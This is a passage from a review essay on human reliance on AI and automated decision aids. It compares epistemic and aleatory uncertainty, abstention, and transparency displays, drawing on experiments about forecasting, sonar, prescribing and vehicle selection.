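Suppose an algorithm is always off by 10, and a person is exactly right half the time and off by 24 the other half. The person's average error is 12, so the algorithm is better on average. But if dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error, average dissatisfaction is about 3.2 with the algorithm and 2.4 with the person. Someone who judges forecasts this way would prefer the person.

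Chance reduces every forecaster's odds of being nearly perfect. According to Chicago Booth, participants preferred their own forecasts, even if worse on average, because they believed these were more likely to be perfect. This could explain why participants in the house-price and insurance experiments relied less on advice with high aleatory uncertainty, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

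*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) suggests a further reason. It reports 16 studies in which people tended to predict the most likely outcome instead of the average one. The two can differ greatly when outcomes are skewed, as medical costs usually are. If nine people in ten have costs of $2,000 and the tenth has costs of $40,000, the average is $5,800, which is wrong for everybody. A system that predicts averages would look poor to someone who hopes to be exactly right, and it would look worse the more the costs depended on chance.

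Dietvorst also suspects that people may be more forgiving of algorithms that learn. He told Chicago Booth that people might give a machine-learning algorithm a better chance of being near perfect than a fixed one with an identical record, because they expect the learning algorithm to improve. He had not tested this. If he is right, people might be more patient with epistemic uncertainty than with aleatory uncertainty, because only epistemic uncertainty suggests that the aid could still get better.

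Dietvorst and Bharti's studies cannot show whether epistemic or aleatory uncertainty has the larger effect on reliance. The algorithm used the best possible strategy in every condition, so the studies did not test the effect of epistemic uncertainty in the algorithm.

Researchers have also compared tasks that involve different amounts of chance. Holstein and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju that examined trust and reliance in diagnostic and prognostic tasks. A diagnostic task involves judging what is already true, such as whether a patient has a disease, while a prognostic task involves predicting the future, such as whether the patient will recover. The uncertainty in a diagnosis is more likely to be epistemic, because a further test might resolve it. But a prognosis can also be uncertain because information is missing, and the two tasks may differ in difficulty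 or in how much people think they know. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of the source of uncertainty only indirectly.

### Errors caused by the weather or by the algorithm

Users may judge an aid by the apparent cause of the mistakes they see it make. The master's thesis *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) compared errors caused by unpredictable weather with errors caused by a faulty algorithm. Students were given a snowfall prediction from a fictitious forecasting service and decided whether a school should close. The school should close if at least 6 inches fell. After each decision, the students saw how much snow had fallen.

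The services' forecasts led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. Each participant completed ten trials with forecasts alone and ten in which the service also displayed its raw data, with symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure and a map of the storm's path. In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, so participants could not use it to spot an error in advance. In the second, the data agreed with the snowfall that followed, so a participant who understood the symbols could notice when the algorithm had miscalculated.

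Short analysed data from 202 students in the first experiment and 161 in the second. There was no significant difference between the experiments in how often students followed the forecast (p = 0.33) or in their accuracy (p = 0.07), but their overall trust at the end of each set of trials was lower in the second (p = 0.04).

This lower trust is weak evidence that people are less forgiving of a faulty algorithm. Participants could infer the cause of an error only from the raw data, which half the trials did not include. The drop in trust seemed to occur mainly with forecasts shown without the data, although Short could not confirm this statistically (p = 0.12). The two experiments were essentially the same in those trials, so the difference may have come from who took part, or from participants comparing the two services they had used.

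The raw data had clearer effects within each experiment. In the second, participants followed the forecast less often when they could see the data, mainly with the less reliable service. They had reason to, because the data sometimes revealed errors, but their accuracy did not improve, probably because many misread the symbols. In the first experiment, where the data could not reveal errors, participants followed the forecast about as often with the data as without it, but made more wrong decisions when they had it. They may have overruled the forecast on the wrong occasions.

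Participants also allowed for chance when nothing on the screen mentioned uncertainty. They were more willing to overrule a forecast of 6 inches than one of 9, since a small error near the 6-inch threshold would change the right decision. Each additional inch from the threshold multiplied the odds of following the forecast by about 2.5 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. This was reasonable, because every forecast that led to a wrong decision was within 2 inches of the threshold.

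### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

A language model's answer can express doubt about the model or about the question. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in the search engine and agreed with it less often. Holstein and colleagues note that participants also performed better, so at least some of the drop in agreement was on wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

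A significant result for one phrase and a nonsignificant result for the other do not alone show that the phrases differ in effect. The two phrases also do not correspond very closely to epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. "I'm not sure" suggests that the system lacks knowledge, but "it's not clear" could mean that the evidence is mixed or that nobody has found the answer yet. Both of those meanings are epistemic, because more research could reduce the uncertainty.

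The difference between the phrases could reasonably affect reliance. "I'm not sure" describes only the system's own knowledge, so a reader may expect a doctor or another website to know the answer. "It's not clear" suggests that others don't know either, which gives a reader less reason to look elsewhere or to prefer their own opinion.

Research on programming suggests that people may benefit when an aid separates likely errors from other kinds of doubt. Holstein and colleagues describe a study by Vasconcelos and others in which an AI system suggested code. Highlighting the parts likely to contain errors made programmers more efficient, but highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability did not help. A low probability can simply mean that there are several good ways to write the same line, as with the question about prime numbers below 5, and then the programmer has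 nothing to correct.

### The direction and size of the difference

The table shows which kind of uncertainty reduced reliance more in each experiment. It omits Dietvorst and Bharti's studies, which varied only aleatory uncertainty.

| Experiment | Larger reduction in reliance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues, one label | Epistemic | Not significant (p = 0.08) |
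| Holstein and colleagues, two ratings | Aleatory, slightly | Not significant at any level |
| Asrzad and colleagues | Aleatory | Reported as a stronger effect |
| Short | Neither clearly | No significant difference (p = 0.33), and indirect |
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure" | Only this phrase had a significant effect, and indirect |

It is therefore unsettled whether aleatory or epistemic uncertainty reduces reliance more. The strongest direct evidence is Asrzad and colleagues' finding that aleatory uncertainty does, but it comes from a single task. Dietvorst and Bharti's account makes it plausible that people react strongly to chance, and the formula for the best weight suggests that this reaction is often a mistake.

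There is much better evidence that reliance depends on the amount of uncertainty than on its source. In Holstein and colleagues' first experiment, when first estimates fell outside the range, widening it from ±3% to ±90% reduced the weight of advice by about 0.29 under the aleatory label and 0.44 under the epistemic one. The estimated difference between the labels was only 0.08 at ±45%, but 0.16 at ±90%. In the second experiment, raising the uncertainty from "very low" to "very high" reduced the weight by about a quarter for both kinds, and the two reductions differed by only 0.02.

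Experiments of this size could miss an effect of the source that is large enough to matter in practice. Holstein and colleagues' first experiment had 80 participants, but it would have needed roughly 840 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in slopes a quarter as large as the slope for aleatory uncertainty.

A larger sample would not reveal a difference in reliance if participants had no reason to respond differently to epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. People pricing houses from the same four facts as the system cannot easily fill gaps in its knowledge, but an experienced sonar operator sometimes can. Holstein and colleagues did not record how much their participants knew about house prices, so their experiments cannot show whether people with relevant knowledge make better use of the distinction.

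## Explanations that fit the kind of uncertainty

Labeling an aid's uncertainty as epistemic or aleatory is more useful when the label comes with information the operator can act on. An explanation, meaning information intended to reduce one of the operator's particular uncertainties, can supply this. To choose an explanation, a designer has to ask what the operator does not know and what she could do if she knew it.

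An explanation can show the operator how large the aleatory uncertainty is and which outcomes remain possible, but it cannot reduce that uncertainty. Knowing this may still help her, because she can stop searching an image for an answer it does not contain.

### What different explanations reduce

| Explanation | What it can make clearer to the operator | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the advice | How the aid reached its answer | Check the reasons against her own evidence |
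| Similar past cases | How such cases turned out, and how closely they resemble this one | Judge the odds, or notice that the comparison is poor |
| Coverage of the training data | Whether the aid has learned from cases like this | Rely more on other sources if it has not |
| Known conditions of failure | When the aid tends to be wrong | Find out whether those conditions hold |
| Range of outcomes | How widely the result could vary | Plan for the bad end of the range |
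| Competing options | Which answers remain plausible | Look for evidence that separates them |
| Abstention | Whether the aid has a sound basis for any advice | Decide without it |

Reasons are the most familiar type of explanation. Sonar software might highlight the smooth outline and straight-edged shadow that led it to mark a contact. The operator then knows how the software reached its answer, but she still has to look at the shadow herself to check whether the answer is right.

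Similar past cases can reveal either kind of uncertainty. Suppose the software retrieves the 20 inspected contacts that most resemble a new one, and 11 of them were mines. If all 20 look like the new contact, the operator learns that images of this sort do not show whether a contact is a mine. If they look nothing like it, she learns that the software has no relevant examples, and she should not use the 11 out of 20 to judge the new contact. Even when the resemblance is close, 20 cases give only a rough estimate of how often such contacts are mines. If half of all such contacts are mines, the number in a sample of 20 will usually be between 6 and 14.

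A list of known failures includes only those that somebody has discovered. If crews have found that layered water causes errors, a warning lets the operator measure the temperature before she relies on the aid. But nobody could write a warning about a type of mine that no one has encountered. A count of similar training examples could still reveal that gap, because the count would be close to zero.

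An aid can give a numerical estimate as a range, such as four to nine hours for a drifting mine to reach a shipping lane. If the spread comes from changeable currents, the crew cannot narrow it, but they can prepare for the four-hour case. When the answer is a category, the aid can list competing options with their probabilities, such as "52% mine, 48% rock". Both formats depend on the software having learned from relevant cases. The percentages in the example mean little if it has never processed an object like the one on the screen.

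### One sonar contact, two screens

A sonar image shows a rounded object about a metre long, and the software gives a 52% probability that it is a mine. If the display shows only that figure, the operator cannot tell why it is so close to 50%. The echo may be ambiguous, because mines and boulders of this size look alike at the sonar's resolution. Or the object may be of a type absent from the training data, such as a new mine with an irregular casing. The table lists what the display could show in each case.

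| | Ambiguous echo | Object type absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Mine 52%, rock 48% | No recommendation |
| Reason for the doubt | Mines and rocks of this size look alike at this resolution | No training example closely resembles this object |
| Supporting evidence | 400 similar contacts inspected, 208 of them mines | The nearest training examples, for comparison |
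| Suggested next step | A second pass, closer or from another angle | A mine catalogue, a specialist or a diver |
| Unlikely to help | Another program's reading of the same image | A second pass judged by the same software |

With the ambiguous echo, the operator should try to get a different view of the object. If she has no time, she should act on the odds and treat the contact as a mine, because missing a mine is usually far worse than taking a detour. The 52% is a sound basis for this decision because it comes from 400 inspected contacts.

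For the unfamiliar object, the display omits the 52% because no comparable record supports it. The operator may recognise the casing from a briefing. If she does not, her uncertainty is also epistemic, and a catalogue or specialist could reduce it. A second pass might give her a clearer view, but the new image would still be unlike anything in the training data. If a diver later identifies the object, the crew should keep the image and the result so that engineers can add both to the training data.

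Withholding the recommendation helps only if the operator judges such objects better than the software does. Suppose she is right about 75% of unfamiliar objects and the software is right about 50%, with independent errors. If she sees its recommendations and switches in 40% of disagreements, then for every hundred objects she changes 15 right answers to wrong ones and 5 wrong answers to right ones, so her accuracy falls to 65%. If the software abstained, her accuracy would stay at 75%. For ambiguous contacts, showing the recommendation can be better, since an aid that is often wrong is still worth following if she would be wrong more often.

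Software often misclassifies epistemic uncertainty as aleatory, or the reverse, so it will sometimes show the wrong screen. The supporting evidence gives the operator a chance to notice the error. If the display reports an ambiguous echo but the "similar" contacts look nothing like the one in front of her, she can disregard the 52%.

### What clinicians say they would want

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, gave 136 American prescribing clinicians a similar pair of situations. The clinicians imagined an AI agent that prescribes by itself but refers a case to them when its confidence is low. In the ambiguous case, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one. In the unfamiliar case, the training data contained few similar patients. The survey described the situations without using the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

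| What the screen should show | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only (abstention) | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Any other answer | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The shift between the two cases was statistically significant for both displays. About 60% of the clinicians thought the situations called for fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have handled them the same way.

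LaRocco and colleagues had predicted this shift. In their view, the options in an ambiguous case rest on real data, so a summary of them is useful even though the clinician must choose. In an unfamiliar case, the model has no validated basis for any recommendation, and seeing one could harm a clinician who tends to defer to the computer.

Even for the unfamiliar patient, however, abstention was not the majority choice, and more than a third of the clinicians still wanted to see the competing drugs. They may have thought a list of candidates would be a useful reminder for any patient. The relative confidence values beside each drug are harder to defend, because a lack of similar patients makes them unreliable.

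The clinicians stated their preferences without using either display, so the survey cannot show which one would lead to better prescriptions. Most of them came from a single university hospital system. They were also asked whether the two situations differed before they were asked what the screen should show in each, which may have prompted some to give different answers for the two. The descriptions stated the cause of the uncertainty as a fact, whereas a real system would have to estimate it. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real patients often present several sources of uncertainty at once, but reply that an agent with authority to prescribe needs some signal for each decision, even an imperfect one.

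### Advice from an aid that sometimes abstains

Whether people like the idea of an aid that abstains is a separate question from how they respond to one. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested the response with 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or paying off a debt. Each person answered, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change the answer. For one group, the adviser always gave a recommendation. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The experimenters had told this group that the adviser would offer advice when it was likely to help.

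On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. The table shows how often participants switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | Adviser had always advised | Adviser had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows was significant, but the small fall among everyone else could be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems mainly to have prevented a decline in acceptance, rather than caused a rise. When their first answers were wrong, those with the constant adviser accepted 57% of its recommendations early on and 41% later. Among those with the selective adviser, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

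Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort. Confident people have to weigh every recommendation against their own opinion, and an adviser that speaks less often spares them some of this. The self-rated experts did report less effort with the selective adviser (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6). But effort accounted for only an estimated 2 percentage points or so of the 15-point difference, which leaves most of it unexplained. Where the selective adviser abstained, the constant one recommended an alternative that was no better than a good first answer. This could have irritated people, but the experimenters looked for signs that such disagreements explained the decline and found none.

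The experiment shows how an adviser's abstentions affect people, but the abstentions were assigned at random and so were unrelated to either kind of uncertainty. The recommendations were also always sound, so accepting more of them could not be misuse. If the adviser had sometimes been wrong, the experts' greater willingness to switch might have led them to abandon some correct answers. The experiment also didn't test a message that gave a reason for abstaining, such as a lack of similar cases in the training data. A sonar operator would need at least such a reason, because she might otherwise take silence to mean that the software had found no mine.

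### What transparency does to misuse and disuse

Transparency means showing the operator the information or reasoning behind the advice. Designers often distinguish three levels: the aid's goals, the reasoning behind its advice, and the outcomes it projects if the operator follows that advice. Several experiments have compared these levels in a task where participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, and an aid recommends one. The better choice depends on how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use, how easily others could discover it, and conditions such as rain along its route.

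In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) varied how much money participants lost by choosing badly. Participants could pay a fee to check the automation's advice with a calculator. When the stakes were high, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display reduced the number of checks and removed the extra time that participants otherwise took over risky decisions, but it did not make decisions more accurate or change workload.

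Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit. It is a benefit if the display gave participants the information they would have got from the calculator, but they might also have checked less because they felt better informed than they were. The unchanged accuracy does not distinguish between these explanations.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 participants an automated aid whose information was accurate on either 65% or 90% of missions. One display showed the score the aid had calculated for each vehicle. A more transparent display also showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and how much each had changed the score. To get full credit for accepting correct advice, participants also had to judge correctly whether the aid's information was accurate,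 so they could not do well just by agreeing with it.

The more transparent display made decisions faster and more accurate, and it lowered workload. It also eliminated the extra disuse that came with the 65% aid, but did not reduce the extra misuse that came with the 90% aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check an aid less when it has usually been right, and then the details on the screen cannot help them. Someone who checks every recommendation finds a fault about one time in three with the 65% aid, but only one time in ten with the 90% aid.

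*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) used an aid that recommended the wrong vehicle on a quarter of missions. Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a more transparent one. When the aid had overlooked a storm, for example, the storm's symbol was missing from the transparent display's graph. When it had miscalculated the storm's effect, the number on the graph differed from the one on the map. Some correct recommendations contained similar but harmless mistakes, so a mistake alone was not a reason to reject the advice.

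Students accepted more of the correct advice with the transparent display. The increase was 0.70 standard deviations among those who saw no confidence information and 0.57 among those who did. They also decided faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the aid more. But they did not reject wrong advice more often, even though every wrong recommendation came with a visible mistake.

The students accepted more right advice but no more wrong advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart as well as more inclined to agree. The whole benefit came from a reduction in disuse, the rejection of right advice.

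In an experiment with this task, however, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that a more transparent display sped up decisions without making them more accurate. But when they pooled their research group's studies, transparency improved accuracy, saved time, lowered workload and raised trust.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Misuse and disuse | Time and workload |
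|---|---|---|---|
| Loft and colleagues | No improvement | Less checking of advice | No extra time for risky decisions, workload unchanged |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Higher | Removed extra disuse of the 65% aid but not extra misuse of the 90% aid | Faster, lower workload |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Higher | Less disuse, misuse unchanged | Faster, lower workload |
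| Tatasciore and colleagues | No improvement | No improvement in use of the aid | Faster |

The evidence is weaker for tasks where the situation keeps changing. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance in such a task. People with the aid did better than people without it but worse than the aid alone. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has also failed to offset the effects of time pressure or a second task. An operator who is short of time may have no attention left for an explanation.

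All the vehicle experiments concern epistemic uncertainty. The better vehicle could always be calculated from the information on the screen, and the aid went wrong by leaving something out or miscalculating. The experiments show that a person can use an aid's reasoning to resolve some doubt about its advice, but they do not show whether a transparent display would help with an ambiguous echo, where the software may make no error in reasoning and still be wrong half the time.

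### How an explanation can make wrong advice persuasive

The main objection to explanations is that they can persuade people to follow wrong advice while leaving them feeling informed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the used-car experiment in which richer displays led participants to follow the AI more often, gives recent evidence of how this happens. Its 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable. A language model assessed each price from the photographs alone, the specifications alone, and both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two.

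The experimenters chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as evidence.

| Separate assessments | Followed right advice: hidden → shown | Overruled wrong advice: hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
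| Disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, showing them made participants a third less likely to catch the AI's errors. Their overall accuracy still rose, from about 62% to 66%, because they also followed right advice more often, and the AI's advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. The same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

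Two assessments by one model can share the same mistake, as two sonar programs can if they learned from the same images. Participants may have taken the two assessments for independent opinions, but the experiment does not establish this. Each group of cars included only eight with wrong advice, so a few unusual cars could have influenced the results. Disagreement between assessments may also be a better warning in real systems than it was in this experiment.

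Half the participants also read explanations of the advice. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy improved, but there was no sign that people had become better at spotting errors.

Earlier research is consistent with this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. It also describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people how a model worked could make them less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they studied the model and not the case. Other experiments found that explanations with no real content can raise trust, and that people can overestimate how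 well an explanation has helped them understand a model.

The danger for the sonar operator is greatest when an object is unfamiliar to the software. Software that has never processed the new mine may still classify it as a boulder and highlight its irregular outline as the reason. The outline is irregular, so the explanation is accurate, but it omits the fact she needs, that the training data contained no mines with irregular outlines.

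### Explanations that the operator can check

The usual reply, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* adopts from Fok and Weld, is that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The written explanations in the used-car experiment described how the model had produced its advice but gave no new evidence about the car. In the vehicle experiments, by contrast, participants could compare the aid's graph with the map to see whether the aid had left out a storm.

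An operator who always follows a 75%-reliable aid is right 75% of the time, and an explanation that only persuades her to follow it can't raise her accuracy above that. If a check exposes 40% of the aid's errors and wrongly casts doubt on 5% of its correct answers, her accuracy rises to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 81%.

Some evidence suggests that people use such opportunities. In one experiment that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reviews, inconsistencies within an explanation led people to rely less on an AI's answers specifically when the answers were wrong. The 131 students in the vehicle experiment also became better at telling right advice from wrong, but only by accepting more of the right advice. If being able to check the advice were enough, they should also have caught more of the errors on the graph.

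Evidence helps only if a person looks at it and understands it. The students who saw a weather service's raw data gained nothing from it, probably because many misread the symbols. One way to get people to consider the evidence is to make them think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* notes that such measures reduce overreliance but demand more effort.

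Another option is to show the evidence and leave out the recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out that most transparency experiments combine extra information with a recommendation, which may encourage people to defer to the computer. Their experiment varied the two separately. A screen with only the evidence resembles the one nearly half the clinicians wanted for an unfamiliar patient. It suits cases where the software can measure something useful but has no basis for a conclusion. For the new mine, it might show the object's length and the height of its shadow.

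Operators can be given some useful information before the task begins. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested an aid that recommended how a ship should avoid a collision. Participants who were told in advance which features of the situation the aid used followed it more and performed better. In a second experiment, confidence estimates beside each recommendation brought no benefit. An operator who knows which features an aid uses can also work out what it leaves out. If she learns that her software has no access to charts, she has a reason to open the chart herself, and she needs to learn this only once.

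### Combining reasons with uncertainty

Tomsett and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI systems for military analysts should be both interpretable and able to report their own uncertainty. Their two camouflage examples, described earlier, show why analysts need both. When the enemy adopts a new pattern, an explanation that highlights a vehicle's outline may look sensible, and the analyst can detect the problem only from the high epistemic uncertainty. When a classifier has learned to rely on the paint, its uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem, but an explanation that highlights the paint could reveal it to an analyst who knows that different vehicles share the same pattern.

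The two parts might also support each other. A high uncertainty estimate could prompt the operator to examine the reasons, and the reasons could show her what the uncertainty is about. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested the first of these effects. About half the students in the experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they knew these labels meant 90% and 60%. The experimenters expected students to check the details when confidence was low, and expected the more transparent display to help them most in those cases.

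Low confidence made students less willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong, and it slowed them down and raised their workload. It did not make them significantly better at telling right advice from wrong, and the more transparent display did not change this.

The experiment only partly tested Tomsett and colleagues' proposal, however. The experimenters set how often each confidence level accompanied right and wrong advice, then assigned the levels to individual missions at random. Low confidence therefore meant a higher chance of error, but the display could not show the source of the uncertainty, because nothing specific in the mission had caused it. By contrast, a sonar display that flags an unfamiliar outline shows the operator where to look.

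Some earlier vehicle experiments came closer to this. They displayed the aid's reasoning along with specific uncertainties about the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, this sometimes helped participants, for instance by leading them to accept correct advice more often. Uncertainty about fog concerns one input to the advice, so a participant could ask whether it would change the choice of vehicle. For example, the choice would stay the same if one vehicle would arrive first even in the thickest fog.

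### Layered displays

An operator cannot read seven types of explanation for every contact. A layered display shows the advice and perhaps one line of explanation on the main screen, and the rest on request. The operator can then focus on the explanations she thinks she needs.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested a simple version of this in two experiments with the vehicle task. In part of the task, participants chose for each mission whether to see the basic or the more transparent display. They chose the transparent one on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the stakes were higher. They used the aid no more accurately than when the experimenters chose the display.

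In the experiments, the extra information appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen, which removed two likely obstacles. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that people would study information more thoroughly if they had asked for it, but recognised that people may misjudge when they need help. In an earlier experiment they describe, participants who could request details did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than participants who had to go through everything in a fixed order, and about as accurately. On this evidence, presenting information in layers can save time but has not been shown to prevent errors.

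Designers can use the kind of uncertainty to decide what belongs on the main screen. An operator can often see that an echo is ambiguous, because the image is blurred or the shadow is faint, and she can then ask for past cases or competing options. But she cannot see that an object is missing from the training data. The new mine may look to her like an ordinary boulder in a sharp image, so she would have no reason to open another layer. A warning that the software has no similar examples should therefore appear automatically.

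The aid could also open the detailed layer automatically when its uncertainty is high. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly suggests showing separate assessments only when they conflict and stating what the conflict implies about reliability. This would avoid the false reassurance that agreement gave the study's participants. It would help only if conflict predicted errors, which a crew could test by comparing the software's error rates on contacts with and without a conflict.
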